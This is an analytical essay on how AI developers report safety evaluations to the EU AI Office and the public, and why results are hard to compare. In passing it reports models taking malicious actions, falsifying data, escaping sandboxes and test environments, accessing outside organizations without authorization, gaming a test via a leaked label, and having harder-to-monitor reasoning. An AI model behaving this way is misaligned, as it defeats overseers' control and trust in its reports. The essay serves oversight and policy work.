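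These details matter for a result like Astra's on OpenAI's biology test, which was above or below the warning line depending on how OpenAI counted refusals. A California summary could give only the conclusion, but in a Model Report OpenAI would have to explain the scoring rule and assess what the model could do if it stopped refusing, which is what an official worried about biological weapons most needs to know.

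Measure 7.3 does not require a comparison with another company's model. A signatory meets the requirement by reporting that its model beat human experts on a test the signatory designed, even if no competitor has ever run that test. The AI Office has to compare companies itself.

The signatory must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. An official can use these to check whether the model failed a task or, for example, the grading software misread its answer. Five samples will reveal common problems but probably not rare ones. Astra took malicious actions in 12% of runs in one condition of the UK AI Security Institute's test, so five random runs from that condition would have a 47% chance of including at least one such action. Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. Five of those runs, chosen at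 random, would have a less than 1% chance of including a case, and the AI Office would need about 1,760 samples for a 95% chance of seeing one.

The Code partly accounts for this. A signatory must also supply any individual runs that "materially inform the understanding of a systemic risk", and must provide a sufficiently large random sample if the AI Office later requests one. But the signatory first decides which runs matter, and the AI Office has no reason to ask for more unless it suspects a problem.

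Measure 7.4 requires the signatory to attach any available reports from independent evaluators, as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow. A signatory that used no outside evaluator must show that it met the Code's conditions for going without one. Evaluators keep control over whether to publish their findings, and the Code does not by itself stop them from publishing unfavorable ones.

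Measure 7.5, the last of the content rules, concerns changes that affect how the AI Office should think about risk more broadly. One example is a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow. OpenAI briefly conceded in its launch announcement that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor, and a Model Report would be the natural place for the evidence.

### When the AI Office receives it

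A signatory must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. Measure 7.7 allows redactions only where national security law requires them. A signatory therefore cannot redact a result because it is a trade secret, although California allows developers to do so in their public reports.

A signatory that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must send an interim report without delay. The interim report must cover the reasons for proceeding (Measure 7.2) and the broader changes in risk (Measure 7.5). It does not have to include the evaluation results, so the model could be on sale for about three weeks before the AI Office receives them.

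Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must also update its Model Report when something materially undermines the original justification, such as a serious incident, new tools for the model, or a better test that casts doubt on the old results. The signatory must update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, the signatory will surpass it within a month, or it counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. If the signatory deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the update before releasing the change. No comparable schedule applies to public system cards.

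### What the public receives

Under Measure 10.2, signatories will publish summarized versions of their frameworks and Model Reports if and insofar as this is "necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The measure does not specify who decides what is necessary, so the signatory initially does. A company could argue that the AI Office already has the full report and that publishing a summary would not reduce any risk. Others could argue that outside researchers often find flaws that developers and regulators miss, so some publication is nearly always necessary to assess the risk. Both readings are defensible, so the condition is a weak basis for a public right to see results.

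Even when publication is necessary, the public version can be much thinner:

| | Model Report for the AI Office | Public summary under Measure 10.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | All those relevant to systemic risk | "High-level descriptions" |
| Scoring, elicitation, human baselines | Yes | No express requirement |
| Sample inputs and outputs | At least five per relevant evaluation | No express requirement |
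| Reasons for accepting the risk | Detailed justification | No express requirement |
| Permitted removals | Only what national security law requires | Sensitive commercial information, and details that would weaken safeguards |
| Deadline | Market placement, or up to 15 business days later | None |

Measure 10.2 does not require a number either. Acme, the invented company, might be able to reuse most of its short California report as its European summary, because that report describes the outcome of the risk assessment and mentions the safeguards. The same text would be inadequate as a Model Report under almost every heading. If Acme could show that its model was similarly safe to a reference model, it would not have to publish a summary.

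Readers also have no obvious place to compare summaries. The Commission's page on the Code names the signatories but does not collect their published reports, and Measure 10.2 suggests that companies use their own websites. Several signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, publish system cards or model cards with far more figures than a "high-level description" requires. A company could use one of these cards as its summary, but including the figures would be voluntary, as it is under SB 53.

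The Code's Transparency chapter does not require signatories to publish their model documentation. They are only "encouraged to consider" whether to publish any of it. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial web edition of the text, reproduces the chapter and its explanation of the Model Documentation Form, a template for the basic facts that Article 53 requires. Each item on the form is marked for businesses that build on the model, for the AI Office, or for national authorities. The AI Office gets its items only on request, and it must state the legal basis for the request and ask only for what is strictly necessary.

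Safety results are documented separately from the form, under Measure 10.1 of the Safety and Security chapter, which covers the evaluation documentation that Annex XI requires. Signatories must keep this documentation for at least ten years and provide it when the AI Office requests it. Businesses that build on a model have a right to some information the public lacks. They can ask for what they need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, and signatories normally have 14 days to answer. A bank choosing a model for its customer service could therefore learn more than its customers can, though it would not receive the Model Report.

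### The confidentiality rule

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission, and everyone else involved in applying the Act, to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain, particularly trade secrets and confidential business information. Recital 167, in the Act's explanatory preamble, adds public and national security interests to this list. Article 55 applies Article 78 to any information obtained under Article 55, including evaluation results.

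Article 78's confidentiality rules make an exception for cases covered by Article 5 of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, such as when someone reveals wrongdoing in the public interest. Margoni and King (2026) stress that the public interest therefore limits trade secrecy under the Act. A test score is also not automatically a trade secret. Article 78 restricts the people who receive a Model Report, not the company that wrote it, so a signatory may publish the whole document. The Code expressly allows signatories to give the AI Office access through a public link.

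According to Margoni and King, the Act's general principle is that sensitive information goes to narrow audiences in confidence, while information essential to public accountability is made public. The principle is sensible but does not settle which category safety results belong in. The Act requires a public summary of training content so that people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, can enforce their rights. People whom a model might harm have a legitimate interest too. A detailed account of how to get a model's help with a pathogen is sensitive and clearly belongs with the regulator, but the number of times a model proceeded despite a warning is not sensitive in the same way.

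### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office relied on discussions with the companies for the first year and still uses them. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these "technical compliance dialogues" a "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, gain access to a model to evaluate it, require a company to reduce risks, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks the office's powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI.

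The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million, so a company with €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since August 10, sets out how the Commission can test a model. The Commission may demand access to source code, the model's weights, or a version without the restrictions that ordinary customers face. It can also make the provider switch off logs of what the evaluators did, which would make it harder for the provider to learn the test and train for it. When the Commission appoints an outside expert, it must consider any contracts the expert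 had with AI providers during at least the previous 12 months.

The AI Office took the first formal step on August 24, when it sent out requests for information. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one. Most of the questions reported in the press had little to do with test scores. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that over 30 companies had to explain how they complied with copyright rules. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to explain how they prevent theft of the model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that some providers did not receive the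 request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier was asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents. He warned that the EU could recall models in extreme cases and told providers to "get their house in order" (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

In mid-October Virkkunen said that the AI Office had sent information requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring. The August requests covered the same three subjects, so she may have been describing those letters rather than a second round. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays an earlier news report, connects the requests to OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and to an Anthropic model's unauthorized access to three outside organizations. The AI Office had reportedly judged that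 the documents the two companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient.

Enforcement has also exposed a weakness of confidential reporting. Outsiders depend on the regulator to notice a missing report and tell them about it, whereas anyone can notice when a company fails to publish a required document. In September, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported that the Commission had admitted that OpenAI had not submitted a required report on an incident in May, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service for sharing software packages.

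Lawyers also disagree about how far the AI Office's powers extend before a model's release. The Commission told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce risks begins with a model's main training run. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher whom Soares interviewed, points out that the Act regulates products and builds on concepts such as "placing on the market", which makes it unclear how the AI Office can use its powers over a model still in testing. The deadline for a Model Report also depends on the date the model goes on the market, so an incident can happen before the first report.

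### Comparing reports the public never sees

Supporters of confidential disclosure argue that it allows oversight without giving up secrecy. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) makes the general argument that a regulator under a strict duty of secrecy can examine sensitive material without exposing it to competitors. AI developers may also be more willing to look hard for dangerous abilities in their models if finding one will not produce headlines or give instructions to attackers.

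The AI Office is also better placed than any outside reader to compare results. Suppose two signatories ran the same biology test, but one counted refusals as correct and the other as wrong. Comparing their published scores would be misleading. The AI Office could see both scoring rules in the Model Reports, request the models' answers, and score them all the same way. If the companies had run different tests, it could use its evaluation powers to give both models the same test. That would satisfy the second premise, at least for the AI Office.

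It is less certain that the AI Office has the capacity to read the reports closely. The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under it. If each updated one report every six months, the AI Office would receive 10 to 30 updates a year, on top of the reports for new models. A skilled team could read those closely. But the same experts warned that hundreds of models might pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years, and they urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff. They also wanted it to pay well above normal government rates, because it competes with AI companies for qualified staff.

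The reports will also remain hard to compare without a common way to classify tests and results, such as the taxonomy that some researchers want regulators to maintain. The Code gives the AI Office the information it needs to correct for differences between tests, but someone still has to make those corrections for each pair of models.

Even a perfect comparison would not change launch announcements, because Commitments 7 and 10 do not require the AI Office to publish it, or a developer to mention its Model Report when it presents a model. Buyers, investors and journalists would still see what the company chose to show them. xAI, for example, had no extensive public card for any model before Grok 4.6. If it kept the commitment it made when it signed the safety chapter, the AI Office may have held full reports on models about which the public knew very little.

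Reporting to the AI Office could plausibly affect announcements indirectly. A developer might hesitate to advertise only its most flattering result if it knows an official has the complete results and could see what it left out. The AI Office could also require a company to fix a problem before customers heard of it, which matters more for safety than where a number appears. But OpenAI had signed the Code by August 2025 and launched Astra a month after the enforcement powers took effect, and its announcement still led with capability scores and left the UK institute's findings to the system card.

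## When two safety results can be compared

One model can score worse than another on a safety test because it is more dangerous, or only because its developer tested it differently. The AI Office can often tell which, because a Model Report must explain the testing. Readers of a system card can tell only if the developer chose to publish those details.

### What has to match

Seven features of a test can affect its result:

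| Feature | Example of a mismatch |
|---|---|
| Property measured | One test counts how often a model enters a forbidden system, and another how often it does harm there |
| Tasks | Two developers use different editions of a test with the same name |
| Model version | An outside evaluator tests an early version, and the developer keeps training it |
| Safeguards | One developer turns off the filters that block dangerous requests, and another leaves them on |
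| Elicitation | One model gets a search tool and several attempts, and another gets neither |
| Scoring rule | One grader gives credit for half an answer, and another does not |
| Sample size | One developer uses 40 tasks, and another uses 2,000 |

Results from two different tests can be compared if readers know how the tests differ and can correct for the differences. But a single unexplained difference can hide a real change in a model. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to work out what went wrong in a laboratory experiment. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it used a multiple-choice version with one correct answer per question. Both o3 and an earlier model, o1, scored 59%, so o3 seemed no better at virology.

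SecureBio later gave o3 and o1 its recommended version of the test, in which a model must select every correct answer and no wrong ones. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti report in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) that o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Scores on the easier version may have reached their ceiling.

OpenAI used the harder format for GPT-6 Astra, which scored 55.78%. A reader who compared only OpenAI's two published figures would conclude that its models had become slightly worse at virology since o3. But on the harder format they improved by about 12 percentage points, although the set of questions may have changed a little.

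### How much of a gap chance can explain

A score on a limited number of tasks is an estimate. Its standard error measures how much the score would typically vary if the developer used a new set of similar tasks. If a model passes a share p of n independent tasks, the standard error is √(p × (1 − p) / n).

If a model passes 50 of 100 tasks, the standard error of its score is 5 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is about twice the standard error, so the model's true pass rate could plausibly be from 40% to 60%. Comparing two models adds uncertainty because both scores vary. If each model took 100 tasks and scored about 50%, the standard error of the gap between them would be about 7 points, so a gap of less than 14 points could easily be due to chance.

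Anthropic tested whether its models would escape a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks a model can reach. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. The difference between 3.1% and 3.3% is almost certainly too small to mean anything. With separate samples, Anthropic would need roughly 60,000 scenarios per model to show that this difference is real, but 50 per model would be enough to show that both rates are well below 39%.

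### What a refusal counts as

Suppose a developer gives a model 100 dangerous tasks. The model completes 50, refuses 30 and fails at 20. Its score depends on what the developer does with the refusals:

| Treatment of refusals | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 50 of 100 | 50% |
| Leave them out | 50 of 70 | 71% |
| Count them as successes | 80 of 100 | 80% |

All three scores are defensible, but they measure different things. The 50% score measures how much help a user would get as long as the refusals hold. The 80% score is an upper limit on the model's ability, since it counts every refused task as one the model could have done. The 71% score is a fair estimate of ability only if the refused tasks were about as hard as the others.

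The way refusals are counted can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a competitor's model completes 60 of the tasks, fails at 40 and refuses none. It scores 60% under any of these rules, so it looks more dangerous than the first model if refusals count as failures, and less dangerous if they count as successes. Each developer could truthfully publish a table in which its own model looked safer.

In Astra's system card, OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it compared biology scores with its warning lines, though it also published the raw scores. This raised Astra's score above the 80% warning line on the 60 questions about practical weapons know-how. The two published scores imply that Astra answered 38 questions correctly, refused or sidestepped 16 and got 6 wrong. Excluding those 16 questions would give 86%, which is also above the line. On OpenAI's three other tests of whether Astra could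 help a novice, counting refusals as successes added 4 to 15 points but did not move any score across the warning line.

Readers can compare virology test scores if they know how refusals were counted in each. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 55.78% with refusals counted as failures and 63.11% with refusals counted as successes. SecureBio tested a pre-release version and reported 57.8%, leaving refusals out. A reader who didn't know about these scoring differences could take the three figures for results from different models. If OpenAI had also left refusals out, its score would have been about 60%. The remaining gap of about 2 points is smaller than the standard error on the test's 322 questions, so the three figures are consistent with one another.

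Developers can also test a "helpful-only" version of a model, trained not to refuse requests. OpenAI did this for its tests of the most dangerous biological abilities. But the extra training can change more than the refusals. On a test of predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, the helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the ordinary one 0.40. On a test of which coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells, the helpful-only version scored slightly higher, 0.45 against 0.42.

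The simplest remedy is to publish how many tasks the model completed, refused and failed. Anyone could then calculate all three scores and compare models under the same rule.

### Comparisons within and between developers

Comparisons between one developer's own models are usually the most reliable, because the developer can give them all the same tasks under the same conditions. Anthropic's drop from 39% to 3.1% is therefore persuasive, unless the newer model behaved well because it recognized the test.

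Readers still need to know what such a figure counts. Anthropic's Siren evaluation gives models routine tasks in a weakened sandbox and places something that would help them finish outside it. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) reports that recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but went on to misbehave far less often than earlier models. The 3.1% probably comes from the same evaluation. If so, Anthropic could truthfully have reported a much higher rate of sandbox escape by counting every case in which a model reached outside.

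Two developers could also get very different results from the same sandbox if only one of them explained the rules to the model. O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules, made models reach outside it up to 96% less often.

Even a comparison between one developer's models can favor the newest. For example, Astra refused far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol on a fixed set of hacking prompts. OpenAI had generated those prompts with attacker models instructed to defeat its past models, and it acknowledges that it therefore expects older models to score lower. Part of Astra's lead may come from the choice of prompts. OpenAI also warns against comparing these safety scores with those in its earlier cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change.

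Comparisons between developers are much less reliable. OpenAI reported that Astra went beyond its authorized target 0% of the time, but comparing this with Anthropic's 3.1% does not show whether Astra would behave better than Anthropic's models on the same test. OpenAI gave Astra a difficult or impossible task, while Anthropic gave its models routine work. The companies also defined the boundary differently.

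Some disclosures do not include a rate. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic reported that an outside partner had seen Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it. Readers cannot compare this single incident with a rate, such as the UK AI Security Institute's figure for Astra's malicious actions, without knowing how many times the partner gave Mythos 5.1 the chance to do this.

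### Three cybersecurity results from 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish cybersecurity scores, which look easy to compare because they are percentages and a higher one means a more capable hacker. This table sets out one prominent result for each of three models released in 2026:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | ExploitBench | ExploitBench | CVE Rediscovery |
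| Ability | Turning known flaws into attacks | Turning known flaws into attacks | Finding known flaws again |
| Number of flaws | 41 | 41 | 1,829 |
| Scoring | Partial credit, combined over five attempts | Partial credit, combined over five attempts | Share of flaws found |
| Result | 78.5% | 100% | 89.6% |

The table does not show whether Astra or Mythos 5.2 is more dangerous for hacking, because finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills and an attacker may need both. Each company's result is more useful for comparing its own models. For example, Opus 5.5 scored 81.3% on CVE Rediscovery. The test includes 1,829 flaws, so the 8.3-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

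On ExploitBench, OpenAI gives full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts takes control of the target program, so Astra's 100% does not mean that every attempt succeeded. A model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt would get full credit for about 67% of the flaws.

After publishing Sol's card, OpenAI slightly changed its scoring of ExploitBench, which raised scores a little. It made a larger change to the grading of SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding flaws in the software that runs web pages. The public grading program could not reliably tell whether a model had found the intended flaw, so OpenAI had a second AI agent check the answers for Astra's card. Any difference between the SEC-bench Pro scores in the two cards may therefore partly reflect the change in grading.

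An outside evaluator can avoid many of these problems by testing every model the same way. SecureBio turned off OpenAI's biological content filters for its tests of both Sol and Astra. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, Sol outscored all of the group's previously tested models on three of four knowledge tests. Astra later set SecureBio's highest score on the virology test but scored lower than Sol on another biology test (61.6% versus 67.6%). This approach depends on developers giving the evaluator similar access and enough time.

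### What STREAM asks developers to report

STREAM is a voluntary standard for reporting how a developer tested a model's chemical and biological abilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew it up after consulting 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six categories:

| Category | What a report should state |
|---|---|
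| Relevance to the threat (3) | What the test measures and which threat it concerns; which scores would show or rule out a dangerous ability; an example question and answer |
| Construction and grading (9) | The number of questions; the answer format and scoring; who wrote the answer key and how they checked it; for human graders, who they were, how they graded and how far they agreed; for AI graders, which model did the grading, how it worked and whether anyone checked it |
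| Elicitation (3) | The model version; which safeguards were on and whether testers tried to get round them; the prompts, tools and other methods |
| Performance (3) | The average or best score; its uncertainty and the number of runs; results under other test conditions |
| Baseline (5) | For a human comparison, who took part, how they scored and under what conditions; without one, why it is missing and what readers can use instead |
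| Interpretation (5) | The conclusion and its evidence; what results would have changed it; how performance may soon improve; how long staff had to study the results before release; any notable disagreements |

A report scores 1 point for satisfying a criterion, 0.5 for partly satisfying it and 0 otherwise. Each criterion has a minimum for partial credit and more requirements for full credit. On uncertainty, for example, the minimum is a confidence interval or similar measure, and full credit also requires the number of runs. On safeguards, a developer must at least state which were active and whether it tried to bypass them. For full credit, it must also describe how hard it tried, and it should disclose how much any refusals affected the result.

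STREAM's criteria cover nearly all the features that have to match, so two reports that met them would let readers see why their results differed. But STREAM does not require developers to run the same test. It also grades only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for an honest account of a badly designed test or a very dangerous model.

All the information must appear in one document, so a developer gets no credit for details that readers would have to find in a separate paper. The developer may withhold hazardous details if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes that body's statement in the report.

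Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, which were among the most detailed at the time. They counted how many of the applicable criteria each report at least partly met for each test:

| Report | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 11 of 20 for one laboratory test; 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | At most 11 of 23 for any test |
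| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 for any test |

Developers could improve these results a good deal by copying one another. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report, and eight of those were fully met by at least one. Google gave confidence intervals for the virology test but not human experts' scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. Adding experts' scores to Google's results shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro outperformed experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest.

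No report met the other seven criteria. None included an example question, full details of elicitation, or the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion. The missing elicitation details are the biggest obstacle to comparing results, because readers could not tell whether a low score meant that the model lacked the ability or that the developer had not tried hard enough to elicit it.

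These grades involve some judgment, and all three graders had helped write STREAM. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment before finalizing them. The reports came out before STREAM did, so the grades reflect what developers were doing without it. Astra's card is better in at least one respect, because OpenAI used SecureBio's recommended format for the virology test. But the card's general description of elicitation still lacks detail. OpenAI writes that it tried a variety of methods, "including scaffolding and prompting where relevant". That description alone would not meet STREAM's minimum.

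### Collecting results in one place

Even well-documented results are hard to compare if they are scattered across long cards. Evaluation Cards is a public website and reporting format that brings together results from leaderboards, shared databases and contributors. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) used it in *EVALUATION CARDS* to examine about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks.

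For each result, the site shows whether readers have the settings needed to repeat it, how complete the benchmark's documentation is, who reported the result, and whether scores from different sources or test setups disagree. It also records exactly which part of a benchmark a score covers and how the evaluator calculated that score. These details would help with a test like SecureBio's, where one name covers several versions.

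The results suggest that capability scores are a low standard for comparability. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method. Reuel and colleagues also found that in 180 cases where a developer and an outside evaluator had tested the same model on the same benchmark, the outside evaluators supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers supplied none.

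Most results also have no independent check, since 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had scores from only one party. Where several organizations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the site's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases.

That last figure should be read with some caution, because the site uses the same threshold for every benchmark and doesn't account for sampling error. On a test with 60 questions, the standard error of a single score near 63% is already about 6 points. The collection also draws heavily on public benchmarks, so its findings may not apply to the private tests in system cards.

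EvalCards, an earlier proposal by Ruchira Dhar and colleagues, has a similar name to Evaluation Cards but a narrower purpose. Reuel and colleagues classify it as a partial framework for documenting evaluations, and it has no database of results or tool for monitoring them. A developer could fill in an EvalCard at launch and a site like Evaluation Cards could then collect it, but neither system can recover details that the developer leaves out.

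### A taxonomy of judgment calls

Some researchers want regulators to maintain a taxonomy of standard labels for the judgment calls behind a safety result. A developer would label its treatment of refusals as "failure", "excluded" or "success", for example, and would also label its choices about safeguards, model version and number of attempts. It could still choose its own test and its own rule, but it would have to disclose these choices in the same terms as every other developer.

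Standard labels would also supply the data fields missing from Illinois's requirement for machine-readable summaries. Software could then find every biology result from tests that treated refusals the same way, and warn readers about results from tests that treated them differently.

The main argument for giving this job to a regulator is that someone has to settle borderline cases. For example, OpenAI treats some "safe completions" (replies that give part of an answer but leave out the dangerous details) like refusals. Another developer could reasonably count the same reply as a failure. If companies interpreted the labels themselves, they could use the same label for different practices. A regulator could rule on such cases and update the list as new kinds of test appeared.

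A taxonomy would often show that two results are not comparable, but it would not make them comparable. If one developer tested its model with safeguards on and another with safeguards off, the labels would show the difference, but readers could not calculate how either model would have scored under the other's conditions. If the results differed only in how they counted refusals, readers could recalculate them from raw counts. If they differed in safeguards or elicitation, someone would have to run another test.

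### Fixed tests or fixed reporting

A law could go further and require every developer to run the same named tests in the same way. The main objection is that the tests would soon be out of date, and Astra's card supports this. OpenAI retired an internal set of hacking challenges and a public test called CVE-Bench because recent models had saturated them, scoring too well for the tests to be informative. It also dropped two prompt injection tests for that reason and is considering retiring two of its four biology tests for novices.

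Tests can also turn out to be flawed. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, a model had to decide which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many did. Some interim versions of the model worked out the number from a label in the test software that included "single_true". OpenAI has retired the test. If a law had named it, developers would have to keep running it until the legislature or a regulator changed the rule. They might also train their models to do well on it.

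A law can specify how developers report test conditions and leave the choice of tests open, as SB 53 could have done. Such a rule would have applied equally to CVE-Bench and its replacements. McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM so that developers could meet many of its criteria in a few sentences, so reporting should take only modest extra work for a company that has already run the tests.

This answers the objection about outdated tests, but it makes results somewhat harder to compare, because two developers could describe their tests perfectly and still have no test in common. To address this, a regulator could keep a short list of shared tests outside the statute and revise it every year. Developers would run those tests in addition to their own.

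Developers could also keep results comparable over time by reporting one model's scores on both an old test and its replacement. OpenAI did something like this when it published Astra's scores on two biology tests it was retiring, alongside its scores on the new tests. Readers could then see whether a jump in the numbers came from the model or from the change of test.

Many tests of dangerous abilities, including new and well-designed ones, also measure general knowledge and reasoning, since a model that can fix a failed virology experiment is useful to vaccine researchers too. If safety scores rose with capability scores, a safety table would mostly repeat the capability table, and the strongest model would always look the most dangerous. On tests where a higher score is better, a developer could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety.

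OpenAI's results suggest that the correlation is far from perfect. Astra far outscored Sol on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, and OpenAI also reported a large improvement on ExploitBench. But the two models scored almost the same on two biology tests. Astra scored 0.528 and Sol 0.529 at predicting whether altered viruses would package their genetic material, and on SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test they scored 65.9% and 66.5%. Two models are too few to establish a general pattern, but anyone who compared only their headline scores would have expected a larger change in biology.

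Results from tests of behavior and safeguards can move in the opposite direction from capability. Anthropic's sandbox figure fell from 39% for Mythos 5 to 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, while the company described the newer model as its most capable for cybersecurity engineering. A useful public table would therefore separate what a model can do with its safeguards off from how often it misbehaves and how often its safeguards fail. A score for dangerous ability would matter even if it closely tracked general capability, because a regulator needs to know whether a model has crossed a warning line as well as how it ranks.

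## When a published result gets noticed

The third premise of the argument for mandatory disclosure is that the people who make decisions about models notice the results. Even a well-run and well-documented safety test cannot influence a buyer who never sees the result. Studies of colleges, restaurants and breakfast cereal suggest that whether people notice a result depends heavily on where it appears and how much work it takes to understand.

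### Available, easy to find and salient

A safety result is available if anyone who wants it can get it, and easy to find if they can locate it within a minute or two. It is salient if people notice it while making a decision, even if they had not planned to look for it.

Suppose a bank wants a model to read customers' emails and draft replies. Acme and a competitor charge about the same, and Acme's launch announcement reports a higher score for office work. A table on page 200 of Acme's system card shows that attackers succeeded in 30% of prompt injection attempts, while the competitor's card reports 3% on the same test. The bank's staff compare the two announcements, try both models on some harmless emails and choose Acme. The 30% figure was public and measured the risk that should have worried the bank most, but it didn't affect the choice.

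The staff could have found the figure in seconds by searching the card for "prompt injection", but they would have had to think of doing so. If both announcements had printed the rates next to the price, the staff would have seen them without searching. Similarly, when GPT-6 Astra launched, its prompt injection results appeared only in the system card.

The new state laws mostly make results available. California's requirement to publish "clearly and conspicuously" may help people find a transparency report, and Illinois's machine-readable format may help software find the summaries. But no state requires developers to show safety results to people who came to read about something else.

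### College rankings

Luca and Smith (2013), in *Salience in Quality Disclosure*, used natural experiments to compare how college applications responded to two formats used by U.S. News & World Report, an explicit ranking and an alphabetical list. When the magazine published explicit ranks, moving up one place increased a college's applications by about 1 percentage point. When it listed colleges alphabetically, their underlying rank had no effect on applications.

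Readers of the alphabetical list still had data on each college's quality and an explanation of the ranking method. With some effort, applicants could have worked out the order, but apparently few did, even though choosing a college is an expensive decision. Luca and Smith define salience as "the simplicity of determining a given college's ranking", according to *Rethinking National University Rankings*.

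This is a problem for some of the best ideas for making safety results comparable. If developers published how many tasks a model completed, refused and failed, experts could score every model under the same rule. But most buyers would be like the applicant with the alphabetical list. Someone would have to calculate the scores for them and put the results where they would see them.

### Restaurant grades

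In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station used hidden cameras to show filthy restaurant kitchens. The county responded with a rule that took effect in January 1998. Inspectors gave each restaurant a letter grade, and restaurants had to display it in the window, at first only in some parts of the county. The county had inspected restaurants for years, so the main change was that customers could see the grades.

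Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, studied inspection scores and tax records for 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Before the hygiene grade cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than those with a B. The cards also raised inspection scores by about 5%, and Jin and Leslie estimated that the cards reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%.

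Later work has cast doubt on the estimate for hospital admissions. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) extended the hospital data from 5 years to 26. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the southern part of the state before the grades began, so illness was already falling there. They also found the same apparent effect when they applied the original method to other southern counties, which had not changed their grading.

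Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their result in a reply. They still found a decline relative to central and northern California, but the decline relative to the rest of Southern California was not statistically significant. The grades could explain this pattern if they also improved restaurants in neighboring counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, questioned whether one county's rule could have such a large and immediate effect across the region. Their explanation, the outbreak, seems more likely.

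Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores. The revenue finding matters most here because it suggests that customers noticed the cards and acted on them. The rise in scores is harder to interpret without the hospital result, which Jin and Leslie had used to show that scores rose because kitchens became cleaner, not just because inspectors became more lenient.

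The 20% figure drew a lot of attention, and a short, memorable number like that can influence policy for years before anyone checks it. Ho and colleagues report that nearly 30 jurisdictions adopted restaurant grades after the original study. In 61% of the debates they identified, officials or commentators cited the illness finding.

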